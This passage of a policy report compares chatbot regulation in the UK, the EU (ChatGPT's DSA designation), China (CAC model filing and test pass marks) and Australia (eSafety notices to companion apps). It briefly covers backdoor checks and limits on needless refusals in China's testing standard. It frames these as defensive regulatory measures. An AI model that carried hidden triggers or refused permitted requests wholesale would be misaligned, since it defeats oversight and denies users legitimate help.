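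Reuters reports that the government proposes a new category of AI services under Ofcom's supervision. That seems more sensible than stretching the definition of a user-to-user service to include a conversation between one person and a chatbot. Providers would have to assess the risk of their service producing illegal content and take steps to reduce that risk. Ofcom could investigate and fine those that failed. The harms the government has in mind include child sexual abuse material, intimate images made without consent, fraud, terrorist content, and encouragement of suicide or self-harm.

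The government is also considering exemptions, which could spare a shop whose chatbot only answers questions about deliveries. Thresholds based on size would be risky, because one designed for the biggest assistants would miss smaller companion services like Novi's, which may encourage much more intimate conversations.

DCMS plans to put the regulations before Parliament in 2027, but the duties may take effect some time later because Ofcom will probably have to write guidance or a code first. After Parliament passed the original Act in October 2023, services had almost 17 months before their first risk assessments were due.

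### Should ministers extend the Act by regulation?

The government's main argument for these powers is that it needs to act quickly. In their *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026), the Home Office, the Ministry of Justice and the technology department argued to Parliament that AI services change quickly, that ministers should not have to wait for another suitable bill, and that nobody could write detailed duties before gathering evidence about which measures work. Elena Martellozzo, a criminologist at Middlesex University, broadly supports this. She told Yan that governments should not hand out such powers lightly, but that these are "tied to specific harms" and do not necessarily give ministers unlimited power.

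Baroness Kidron, the founder of the children's rights group 5Rights Foundation, said in the Lords debate on 18 March that taking a power and then holding another consultation was "kicking the problem down the road", according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026). The timetable so far supports her, since the government took more than seven months after the bill became law to open the consultation, and no new duty will apply before 2027. Still, a separate bill on chatbots might have taken even longer, because ministers would have needed to find parliamentary time for it and would probably have consulted first.

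Critics also object to how little control Parliament will have. Section 216A is a "Henry VIII power", which lets ministers change an Act of Parliament through regulations. Both Houses must approve the regulations but cannot amend them. Woods thinks this power and the one in the children's bill could together add the equivalent of a third of the Online Safety Act. According to Parallel Parliament's record of the same Lords debate, a crossbench peer complained that several recent regulations under the Act had been unimpressive and that ministers often presented regulations without an impact assessment.

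Owen Bennett, who used to lead Ofcom's international work on online safety, worries about public trust. He told Yan that the Act needs democratic backing to survive, and that letting ministers change the Act themselves weakens that backing. Elena Abrusci, a law lecturer at Brunel University, called the remaining parliamentary supervision extremely limited, but noted that the original Act already let ministers add offences by regulation.

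Ministers can use the power only for limited purposes, so they cannot regulate a chatbot answer simply because they dislike it. But the definitions, exemptions and thresholds will determine which companies have duties, and Parliament will have to accept or reject them as a package. MPs who dislike one exemption will be reluctant to reject the whole package, because that would leave apps like Lantern unregulated. Publishing a full draft with an impact assessment well before the vote would address much of the criticism.

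Another objection is that the Act's duties fit chatbots poorly. Lauro Fava of the law firm Pinsent Masons expects that chatbots will need tailored rules, which would add complexity to a law he already considers too prescriptive. The definition of illegal content is also hard to apply to chatbots. Content is illegal under the Act if it amounts to an offence, and many offences depend on what a person intended. It is unclear whose intention counts when a chatbot encourages someone to harm themselves and nobody at the company knew about the conversation. The law firm Taylor Wessing points out that if the output does not meet the definition, the provider has no illegal content to act on.

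The government agrees that chatbots need tailored duties, and section 216A lets ministers change the relevant definitions, including the provisions on bots. So the objection doesn't justify leaving the gap open, though it is a good reason to write the regulations carefully. Copying the existing duties with only small changes would be a mistake. The most useful duties for a chatbot would be to test its output and prevent illegal answers, since there is often nothing to take down.

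Privacy is harder to resolve. Ian Murray, the online safety minister, treats the privacy of chatbot conversations as a reason to regulate, because parents cannot see what a chatbot is telling their child "behind a closed door". But people also tell chatbots things they would not tell anyone else, and some use them for their mental health. Abrusci hopes Ofcom and the Equality and Human Rights Commission will make sure ministers respect fundamental rights.

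The effect on users depends on what providers have to do with their conversations. An automatic filter can block an illegal answer without anyone reading the conversation. Human review and reports to the authorities are far more intrusive, and a mistake could have serious consequences for an innocent user. Providers may also make their chatbots refuse to discuss suicide at all, as a precaution. This would prevent a chatbot from encouraging the girl in the example to kill herself, but she might also lose the only place where she had felt able to talk about suicide.

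## How did ChatGPT come under the EU's Digital Services Act?

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" (VLOSE), a category with extra duties under the Digital Services Act (DSA). ChatGPT can search the web, and OpenAI had reported more than three times as many EU users as the category requires. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU* describes ChatGPT as the first generative AI service to enter the Act's strictest tier. Web search can also bring a chatbot under the UK's Online Safety Act, but the EU designation has broader effects because OpenAI must now examine how ChatGPT's design affects matters such as elections and users' mental health.

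### What the Act means by a search engine

The DSA regulates "intermediary services", which carry or store information for others. A mere conduit, such as an internet access provider, only transmits data. A caching service keeps temporary copies to speed up transmission. A hosting service stores information that users provide, at their request. Online platforms such as social networks are hosting services that also make their users' information available to the public.

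Article 3(j), reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825*, separately defines a search engine as an intermediary service that lets users enter queries on any subject to search "in principle, all websites", and that returns results "in any format".

The DSA does not specify whether a search engine is a conduit, a cache or a host, and legal scholars disagree. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that it is a host because it stores users' queries. The classification matters for ChatGPT because the DSA applies only to intermediary services, regardless of how many people use a service.

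### Does writing an answer count as searching?

When someone asks ChatGPT about a train strike in Lyon, the software determines whether to search the web. If it searches, it gets results through outside search providers and writes an answer with links to its sources. Otherwise, the model answers using only what it learned in training.

The argument for calling ChatGPT a search engine is that it does the same job as one. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) points out that Article 3(j) does not require a list of links. Lorente and Gardhouse add that the words "in principle" allow for gaps, since even Google indexes only a fraction of the web. They also cite a recital (an explanatory paragraph) in the EU's AI Act, according to which a chatbot can provide a search engine if it searches, in principle, all websites and combines the results into a single output. Google and Bing now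 also put AI-written answers above their links, so it would be odd to regulate those answers and exempt ChatGPT's.

The main difficulty, which Marco Bassini of Tilburg University sets out in Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*, is that the law treats intermediaries as essentially neutral towards content that other people produce. A search engine points to a newspaper's article, whereas ChatGPT writes its own text and may get the article wrong. Lorente and Gardhouse discuss a similar objection by Hacker and colleagues, who rely on a 2011 ruling of the EU's Court of Justice that a company can lose its status as a host if it gives up its neutral position, for example by promoting its users' content. ChatGPT's role is much more active than that, because it writes the content.

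This objection is weaker than it looks, because neutrality mainly determines whether an intermediary is exempt from liability for other people's content. The DSA treats liability separately from providers' duties. OpenAI could therefore be liable for a defamatory answer and still have to assess the risks of its search engine.

The wording fits ChatGPT well when it searches the web, but badly when it answers from the model alone. An encyclopaedia on a disc also answers questions on almost any subject, but using it is not a search of all websites. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that a model's parameters work somewhat like an index, and that users want the same thing from both kinds of answer, but this stretches the definition too far.

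No court had interpreted Article 3(j) for generative AI when Verfassungsblog published its article in February 2026. OpenAI did not contest the Commission's description of ChatGPT, according to Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*. But the company's statement, quoted in PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Faces Greater Regulatory Oversight by EU*, covered only ChatGPT search, which it said "operates as a search service under the DSA".

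### From 120 million users to designation

OpenAI launched ChatGPT's search feature in October 2024. The DSA requires search engines to publish their user numbers, and in October 2025 OpenAI reported that ChatGPT search had averaged 120.4 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to 30 September. The threshold for designation is 45 million.

The Commission said it was assessing the figure. It aimed to finish in the first quarter of 2026, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*, but took about five months longer. By then OpenAI's declared figure had risen by about a third, to 159.1 million. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) compares this with 364 million for Google Search and 119 million for Bing, until then the only services in the category. Companies calculate these numbers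 themselves, and the Commission does not vouch for their methods, but OpenAI would have had to overcount more than threefold to change the result for ChatGPT.

The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives OpenAI four months from notification to comply with the new duties, "i.e. by January 2027". If the Commission notified OpenAI on the day of the announcement, the four months end on 31 December, so the end-of-December date in the Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) is effectively the same deadline. MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU's DSA* (2026) wrongly gave the end of November.

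On the day of the designation, OpenAI said it was preparing to comply. The stricter duties do not apply until the deadline, so nobody can yet judge how well they work for ChatGPT. OpenAI already had the lighter duties that apply to all search engines. The Commission, and OpenAI in its reports, had treated those duties as covering ChatGPT since 2024.

### What OpenAI must do about a risk to minors

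The DSA's risk duties extend to the protection of minors and to serious effects on physical and mental well-being. They therefore cover the kind of harm that could come to a 14-year-old girl who spends several weeks asking ChatGPT how to eat less, even if all the replies are legal.

Article 34 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires OpenAI to identify and assess systemic risks from the design, functioning or use of its service. For this risk, OpenAI would need to estimate how many EU users are children, including those who lie about their age. It would also need to test the model with long conversations like the girl's, not only single questions. The assessment must also take account of regional and linguistic differences, according to PPC Land's *Systemic risk*. Language matters because a safeguard that works in English may fail in another language,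 such as Estonian.

OpenAI must repeat the risk assessment every year and before deploying "functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on the risks. It is unclear whether a new model counts as a new functionality. It probably should if the model changes how ChatGPT responds to a vulnerable child, even if the app looks the same. MLex reported before the designation that these rules might significantly affect how quickly OpenAI could update ChatGPT's models. However, OpenAI carries out the assessment itself and does not need the Commission's approval before a launch.

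Under Article 35, OpenAI must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it has found. The Act's examples include adapting algorithms, verifying ages and offering parental controls. OpenAI could train the model to recognise signs of an eating disorder, or have the app interrupt very long sessions and suggest a helpline. Bassini thinks the Commission will be able to require measures inside the app, possibly including emergency mechanisms for users in immediate danger. OpenAI chooses the measures, and the Commission can later find them inadequate. Article 35 does not set a fixed minimum for AI services, unlike section 22(3) of Australia's Standard.

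Article 37 requires an independent audit every year. OpenAI selects and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor some reason to avoid upsetting its client. Auditing a chatbot is also harder than auditing a social network's complaints process, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. The auditor would have to run many test conversations or check OpenAI's own tests closely enough to trust them. There is also no accepted standard for how a chatbot should treat a teenager with an eating disorder. Australia's rules raise much the same difficulty because they don't define "immaterial" risk.

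The advertising duty in Article 39 became relevant to ChatGPT only a week before the designation. On 24 August, OpenAI began showing ads below ChatGPT's answers to users on its free and cheapest paid plans in 31 markets. The company must now publish a searchable archive of these ads, including the main criteria used to target them at particular groups.

Olaizola Rosenblat explains why this may reveal less than it should. Advertisers give OpenAI "context hints" about the conversations in which their products may be relevant. A company selling diet pills, for example, might ask for its ads to appear beside conversations about losing weight. OpenAI could argue that it doesn't have to disclose such a hint because it describes a conversation rather than a group of people. She recommends that the Commission issue guidelines to close this loophole.

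Article 40 lets outside researchers who pass a vetting process request internal data to study systemic risks and check whether OpenAI's measures work. For example, they might ask how often ChatGPT gives dieting advice to accounts that probably belong to minors, and whether a change to the model reduced this. Other researchers have a right only to publicly accessible data, which is much less useful for studying a chatbot than a social network because most chatbot conversations are private.

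Even vetted access may be slow to produce results. PPC Land reports that Germany's DSA regulator had received only eight applications by the end of 2025, and applicants had withdrawn six of them. Researchers studying ChatGPT will also need ways to analyse conversations without exposing the people who had them.

Classifying ChatGPT as a search engine leaves a gap in protection for children. Article 28 requires online platforms to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for minors, and bans them from showing minors ads based on profiling, but its wording does not cover search engines. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that part of ChatGPT is also an online platform, because paying users can build "custom GPTs" with their own instructions and publish them for others. If the Commission accepted this argument, Article 28 would apply to that part. For the rest of ChatGPT, protection for minors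 would still have to come mainly from the risk duties.

If OpenAI fails to comply, the Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. But enforcement is slow. The Commission designated the shopping site Temu in May 2024, opened proceedings that October, and fined it in May 2026. At the same pace, a first fine for OpenAI would come in the second half of 2028.

### Do the duties stop at the search function?

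OpenAI's user figures count only people who used ChatGPT's search feature, but the Commission designated "ChatGPT" and called it a "hybrid service". It didn't explain in its announcement how far the duties extend. According to MLex, a cross-party group of EU lawmakers had already asked the Commission in December 2025 whether it would treat search and conversation as one service or two. The full decision might clarify this, but Tobias Mast noted in Leibniz-HBI's *Stricter EU Rules for ChatGPT* (2026) that the Commission had not published it by 3 September.

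The uncertainty matters for the 14-year-old. ChatGPT might search the web when she asks how many calories a teenager needs, then answer her next 40 messages over the following hour without searching. On the narrowest reading, the new duties cover only the first answer.

The Commission has divided services in this way before. According to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026), it designated Snapchat for its social networking component and not for messaging. The Commission also based WhatsApp's designation on the users of its Channels feature, which broadcasts posts to followers.

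The comparison is not very close, though. People know whether they are sending a private message or reading a public channel. ChatGPT's users get answers with and without web search in one conversation, and the software usually decides when to search. If the duties covered only search, a technical decision by OpenAI could change whether they applied from one message to the next. OpenAI could also reduce its duties by making ChatGPT search less often, much as the provider of the imaginary Harbour app could avoid the UK Act by removing web search.

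The wording of Article 34 supports a broader reading because it requires OpenAI to assess risks from its service "and its related systems, including algorithmic systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may qualify as a related system. The European Commission also says the designation allows it to investigate ChatGPT's functionalities and, where applicable, "any related system", although the power to investigate a system does not prove that every duty applies to it.

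The case for including the underlying model is stronger than that for including the whole chat function. The model interprets search results and writes the answer, so the search service depends on it. OpenAI cannot properly assess the risks of those answers without assessing the model. If OpenAI then retrains the model to respond more safely to signs of an eating disorder, ordinary conversations will probably improve too.

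A search-only assessment might still miss some risks. A teenager could become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT through months of conversation that rarely involve the web. OpenAI might test the model thoroughly on factual questions and never examine that risk. To cover such harm to minors, the Commission would need to treat the conversation as a related system, or treat ChatGPT as a single service.

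Even under the broadest reading, the designation applies only to ChatGPT. If another company licenses the same model for its own app, that app does not become part of a designated search engine.

### How the AI Act divides the work

The AI Act puts separate duties on developers of general-purpose models. Under the Act's *Recital 118*, the DSA's risk management rules apply to models built into a very large platform or search engine that the Commission has designated. Regulators should presume that the provider has met the corresponding AI Act duties, unless significant systemic risks that the DSA does not cover emerge in the model.

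So the DSA would deal with how ChatGPT treats the 14-year-old, and OpenAI should not have to manage that risk again under the AI Act. The AI Act has a larger role when the danger comes from the model's capabilities, regardless of where people use it, such as an ability to help someone develop a biological weapon. The two laws overlap somewhat, because the DSA also covers risks to public security, and Lorente and Gardhouse count help with designing biological threats among ChatGPT's public security risks.

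Some duties in each law have no close counterpart in the other, such as the DSA's advertising archive and the AI Act's technical documentation for models. Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* warns that the two sets of duties don't fully correspond and that some may conflict.

The presumption could also create a gap if the Commission leaves the hybrid question open. OpenAI might argue that the DSA covers only ChatGPT's search function, and that the designation satisfies the AI Act's corresponding duties for the whole model. It should not be able to rely on both arguments, and the exception for uncovered risks ought to prevent that, but only once someone has identified such a risk. A recital also only guides how courts and regulators interpret the law and is not itself binding.

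The Commission has a central role under both the Digital Services Act and the AI Act. Its AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and the Commission has proposed that the office also oversee AI systems embedded in very large platforms and search engines, according to a document from the Council of the EU. Under that arrangement, the same staff could compare OpenAI's evidence about the model with what the company reports about ChatGPT.

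### What the designation means for other chatbots

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said when announcing the designation that the Commission "will not hesitate to designate any platform that meets the threshold". Any assistant that searches the live web could therefore also be designated once it has 45 million monthly users in the EU.

AI features can also come under the strictest rules if they are part of a service the Commission has already designated. Google's AI summaries are part of Google Search, and researchers at AlgorithmWatch are using Article 40 to investigate whether the summaries divert readers from news sites. The Commission opened proceedings over Grok in January 2026 because Grok is built into X.

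Being a search engine has some advantages for a chatbot company. In July 2026 the Commission made a decision under the Digital Markets Act, a separate competition law, that could give chatbots access to Google's search data. To qualify, a chatbot must have search functions and meet that law's definition of a search engine, according to Search Engine Journal. But under the DSA, the label is expensive for a very large service. Verfassungsblog cites estimates that compliance costs a single large platform from $150 million to €260 million a year. A competitor just below the threshold avoids the extra duties, even if its chatbot is riskier.

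Companion apps are harder to bring into this tier. An app like the imaginary Lantern, which never searches the web and keeps every conversation private, does not meet the definition of a search engine or an online platform. Even if it had 100 million EU users, many of them children, the Commission would have no clear basis for designating it.

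## How does China's internet regulator control model developers?

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the model itself more closely than any other content regulator. Before a company can offer a general chatbot to the Chinese public, it must show officials how it handled its training data and let them test the model with its filters switched off. eSafety, Ofcom and the European Commission do not approve chatbots before launch. The CAC uses the same procedure to enforce political censorship, which makes it hard to judge whether the procedure would suit other countries.

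### From recommendation algorithms to chatbots

The CAC's AI rules grew out of its rules for feeds and videos. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could influence public opinion have had to assess their security and file details with the regulator. In January 2023, a second set of rules extended the filing requirement to tools that generate synthetic text, voices and images. According to the law firm Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), an overview of Chinese AI regulation, these rules also cover companies that only supply the technology.

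In April 2023 the CAC proposed requiring every company to submit a security assessment before offering generative AI to the public, as AGORA's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* shows. The final rules, which the CAC issued with six other national bodies, took effect that August. Their Article 17 limits assessment and filing to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a phrase broad enough to cover almost any general chatbot.

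Article 9 of the final text, translated in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), makes the provider responsible as the producer of the content. Its responsibility therefore does not depend on whether a chatbot's answer counts as a user's post, a question that remains open in the UK. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the model through further training and report the matter to the authorities. Officials can also demand an explanation of where the training data came from and how the algorithm works.

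### How a company files a model

The Guangzhou government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies, sets out the steps for launching a chatbot with a model the company has trained. The company gets a form from the provincial branch of the CAC, tests its own model and writes a safety assessment. It submits the form and assessment with its privacy policy, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. It must also give officials test accounts, some with the added moderation layer and some without.

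Provincial officials read the documents and test the model. If they are not satisfied, the company has to revise its paperwork or change the model and then apply again. Otherwise, they pass the application to the CAC's national office, which reviews the documents and runs its own technical evaluation. The company gets a filing number only after passing both rounds, and if it fails the second, it has to start again from the first.

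Filing a model works like applying for a licence, because officials can send the model back for changes before anyone may use it. By contrast, under the 2022 rules, a company files a recommendation algorithm within ten working days after launch. The model process is also officially only a filing, and Article 17 does not mention approval.

An app company that connects directly to a model someone else has already filed registers with the local branch of the CAC and doesn't have to submit a safety assessment. The model's developer therefore does most of the compliance work, whereas in Australia the main duties fall on the company that offers the service to consumers.

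### What a model has to score

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out the tests. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and replaced a technical document from February 2024. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, lists all 31 risks that a model must avoid. Eight come under "socialist core values", including subversion, separatism, terrorism and pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven concern other people's rights, such as privacy and health. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

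| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | Random sample | No more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Training data, human check | 4,000 items for each type of media | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, software check | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to questions on all 31 risks | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
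| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions from a bank of at least 500 | No more than 5% refused |

The 90% pass mark applies to the model's output before any other processing, so a company can't pass by putting a keyword filter over a badly trained model. Without the limit on refusals, the easiest way to pass would be to build a chatbot that refuses anything sensitive.

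The company writes its own test questions and must update them at least once a month. It must also check the model for backdoors (hidden triggers that change the model's behaviour) and have a process for repeating its safety assessment after an important update.

These pass marks are much clearer than Australia's undefined "immaterial" risk, but they are averages, so a model can do very badly on one risk and still pass. Each of the eight risks in the first group needs only 50 questions in a bank of 2,000. A model that gave unacceptable answers to every question about promoting terrorism, and acceptable answers to everything else, would score about 97.5%. It could also pass the refusal test, where a single risk may account for only 20 of the 500 questions, or 4%. Officials would probably notice such a failure in their own tests, but the standard does not set a separate pass mark for the gravest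 harms.

The catalogue entry for *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025) classes the standard as recommended, not mandatory. In practice, its main purpose is to support filing, so a company that ignores it risks failing the review. CSET questions how enforceable the stricter measures are, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

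### Labels and human-like chatbots

Two newer sets of rules deal with problems that filing does not solve. The first, in force since 1 September 2025, requires providers to put a visible or audible label on synthetic content that could mislead people and to record its origin in the file's metadata. Social networks and other platforms must check uploads for this metadata and tell users when content is, or may be, AI-generated. App stores must check how the generative AI apps they list will label their output.

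The labelling rules therefore apply both where someone makes an image and where it spreads. They also cover popular assistants, which Australia's duty to mark output may not cover. The Chinese rules ban people from maliciously removing labels, but a screenshot loses the metadata. A user can also ask for a file without a visible label if the provider explains the user's obligations and keeps a record.

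The second set of rules covers AI that imitates a human personality and offers emotional interaction. The CAC and four other bodies adopted them on 10 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for Administration of Anthropomorphic Artificial Intelligence Interaction Services* (2026), and the rules took effect on 15 July. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) lists users' emotional dependence, which Australia's codes don't address, among the risks that prompted the rules.

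Providers must assess safety before launch and again when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. The monthly threshold is low enough to cover fairly small companies. Novi's companion service would reach it with its UK users alone. It is too early to know whether the rules reduce dependence. Few companies seem to have filed under them so far, as only one of the 133 services that completed filing in September and October 2026 was a human-like service.

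### What the CAC has enforced

By 31 October 2026, companies had filed 1,245 generative AI services and registered another 955 apps or features that use filed models, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Xinhua's *Over 700 generative AI large model products complete filing in China* (2025) put the number of filed services at just over 700 in December 2025, so the procedure has not stopped companies from launching new products. The CAC's filing notices do not include how many applications fail or how long approval takes. An app must display its model's name and the filing or registration number, which makes unfiled services easier to spot.

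In April 2026 the CAC began a campaign against the misuse of AI, and companies that had not filed their models were among its first targets. By early July, officials had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, AI agents and other AI products and removed nine open-source datasets, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). The first phase of an earlier campaign had dealt with about 3,500 AI products, according to MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative*.

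The 14,000 products suggest that many companies ignore the filing rules. At the end of June, only 988 services had completed filing and 598 registration, according to TMTPost's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). Xinhua gives no breakdown of the 14,000, so some may have had a number but broken other rules.

The campaign's second phase looked much more like ordinary content policing. By early September, officials and platforms had removed more than 5.6 million items and acted against 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026). The report gives examples of seven types of offence, of which six concern people's accounts, including some that posted fake disaster footage or crude AI parodies of classic novels. Only one concerns AI services, which had hosted chatbot characters with pornographic profiles and conversations.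 Companies that refused to fix such problems faced warnings, fines, removal from app stores or closure.

All these figures come from the government, and state media partly hid the names of the offenders. The reports do not show that the CAC has penalised a leading developer, and they praise Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu for improving their controls. The large companies may be complying, or the CAC may prefer to deal with them privately.

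### What falls outside the rules

The 2023 rules apply only to services for the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there. A developer could therefore train a very capable model, use it for its own research and never file it. The checks on training data apply only once the company wants to launch, perhaps months after training ends. The rules also exclude products solely for users abroad, and the CAC took the same approach in its draft rules on human-like AI, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*.

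This scope makes sense for a regulator of public information, but it leaves out dangers that arise inside a laboratory. The list of 31 risks also reflects the regulator's original job. It includes harm to the national image but has no separate entry for helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack.

### Why the system is enforceable

A developer that wants Chinese customers has a strong reason to cooperate before launch, because it may lose access to the market without a filing number. After launch, a regulator usually has to find a breach, prove it and wait for the company to respond.

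Most of the developers are also Chinese companies, whose staff and assets the authorities can easily reach. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft the testing standard. Their involvement probably made the tests more practical, but it may explain why a model can pass even if one in ten of its answers is unacceptable.

The CAC can also act through other companies. Huawei's app store now checks whether generative AI apps have filed and whether they label their content, and Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo vet apps for their own stores. If a foreign service breaks the rules, Article 20 requires the CAC to have other bodies take "technical measures" against it, which in practice can mean blocking it.

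Foreign companies therefore tend to enter the market with Chinese partners. Mercedes-Benz won approval in November 2025 for an AI assistant that uses a model from Douyin, according to the Beijing government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025). Apple won approval for its AI service in July 2026 and will reportedly work with Baidu and Alibaba, according to Tate's *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China* (2026).

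### Could the tests exist without the censorship?

The rules heavily restrict political speech. A company must keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords, with at least 200 for each risk under "socialist core values", and update it every week. It must also monitor what users type and suspend those who repeatedly enter forbidden material. Terms such as "harming the national image" are so vague that a cautious developer will block much lawful criticism.

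The limit on refusals can make this censorship harder to see. The questions a model should answer must include some on China's political system and history, so a developer that blocked these subjects entirely would fail. The developer has to train the model to give answers that officials will accept. A student who asks about the Communist Party's past may then get a fluent official account with no sign that anything is missing. Because officials also test the model without its moderation layer, some of this bias is likely to be in the model itself, and companies that build on the model can't simply switch it off.

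Much of the testing could work without censorship. A democratic regulator could sample training data for child abuse images, test the unfiltered model, limit needless refusals and require new tests after major updates. It could replace the 31 risks with a short list of harms that its parliament has defined in law, and set a separate pass mark for each. The labelling rules and the user thresholds for companion apps don't depend on censorship either.

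The power to withhold approval is harder to separate from politics. Even with a short list of harms, officials who can delay a launch without giving public reasons can pressure a developer over answers the government dislikes. A country that copied this part of the system would need to publish its test methods and its reasons for each refusal, and let companies appeal to an independent court.

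## What have transparency notices got out of AI providers?

eSafety's transparency notices, which require providers to answer written questions about safety, have given Australians a detailed account of how four small AI companion companies protect children. They have revealed very little about the developers of the most capable models.

### Why a company has to answer

Australia's communications minister sets the Basic Online Safety Expectations under the Online Safety Act. They took effect in January 2022, and an amendment in May 2024 added safety measures for generative AI. According to eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations Regulatory Guidance* (2025), the expectations cover more kinds of harm than the codes and standards, including some material that promotes self-harm but is too mild to count as class 1 or class 2. eSafety can therefore ask about problems that no code requires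 a company to fix.

If a company ignores the Expectations, eSafety can only publish a statement saying so, but ignoring a notice is a breach of the law. The company gets at least 28 days to respond and must answer every question in eSafety's template as far as it can, even where the answer is commercially confidential. eSafety can also make a simple information request, but there is no fine for ignoring one.

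A corporation that fails to answer a notice faces a maximum penalty of A$825,000 (five times 500 penalty units, at A$330 a unit). eSafety described this as a daily maximum when it announced the companion notices, but its *Key Issues Brief* (2026), prepared for a parliamentary hearing, gives it as the maximum per contravention. The two descriptions are consistent if each day that an answer is overdue counts as a separate contravention.

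By mid-April 2026, eSafety had given 27 one-off notices and eight periodic ones, which require repeated reports. It had taken action over the responses to four of them, from X, Google and Telegram. Telegram answered 160 days late and did not pay the resulting A$957,780 infringement notice. X went to court over another notice.

### What eSafety asked four companion companies

On 16 October 2025, eSafety sent notices to the companies behind Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi. The questions covered July to September 2025, and eSafety published the results in *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* in March 2026.

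The companies had to explain how they checked ages, enforced their terms of use and staffed their safety work. They also had to describe how they tested their models, filtered prompts and outputs, and kept harmful material out of training data. eSafety asked for technical details too, including the name and version of every model in use and the error rate of every detection tool.

eSafety chose these apps partly because they were among the most popular companions with Australian children. In its survey of 1,950 children aged 10 to 17, 5% had ever used Character.AI, 1% had used Chai, and fewer than 1% had used each of the other two. But 79% had used some kind of AI companion or assistant, mostly assistants. The notices therefore covered only a small part of children's chatbot use.

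### What the companies answered

None of the four had robust age checks. They relied on app store ratings, users stating their own age, or both. Chai took no action when it found users below its minimum age, while the other three suspended or banned them. Chub AI said it had blocked its explicit companions in Australia from July 2025, but Australian users who searched for some of them saw a message suggesting they use a VPN, which hides a user's location.

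The table summarises eSafety's findings on other safeguards. "New" abuse material is material not yet in investigators' databases. Red-teaming means trying to make a model fail in order to find its weaknesses.

| Safeguard | Character.AI | Chai | Chub AI | Nomi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response to self-harm in prompts | Referred users to support | No referral | Did not look for it | No referral |
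| Checks on prompts for new child abuse material | All models | None on 22% of models | Keyword list only, on 56% of models | None on 33% of models |
| Checks on outputs for the same material | All relevant models | All relevant models except one hosted by a partner | None | None on 50% of models |
| Red-teaming | All models in use | All models in use | Some models | Some models |
| Safety staff | 37 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 |

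Character.AI's 37 staff included 16 moderators, 11 of them contractors. Nomi had only seven employees in total and said they shared the safety work.

The companies also differed in how they treated users who tried to generate child abuse material. Chub AI said it deleted the account when it detected abuse images in prompts, and reported the images to the authorities. Nomi suspended users for seven days if they tried repeatedly, a penalty eSafety considered inadequate. Neither Chai nor Nomi said it reported such material to the police or to the US clearing house for these reports. Character.AI reported known abuse material in prompts but not new material.

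Character.AI confirmed 1,527 reports of child exploitation on its service from users and outside organisations as breaches of its terms, while Nomi confirmed two. Character.AI had far more users, and the figures also depend on how easy it is to report something and how many reports each company confirms, so they don't show that Nomi was safer.

Some of eSafety's published findings are inconsistent. It found that Chai did not refer users to support over self-harm, but also quotes Chai as saying a separate model gave such users "resources and de-escalation". Chai was introducing a new system for these messages, so the statement may describe a later version. For Nomi, the share of models with no output check for self-harm is 17% in the main text but 83% in the chart description.

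The percentages also give every model equal weight. Nomi's figures are consistent with a total of six models, so 17% may be a single model. If that model writes nearly all the conversations, a missing check on it would affect far more than 17% of them. eSafety did not publish the models' names or how much each company used them.

### What changed, and what probably caused it

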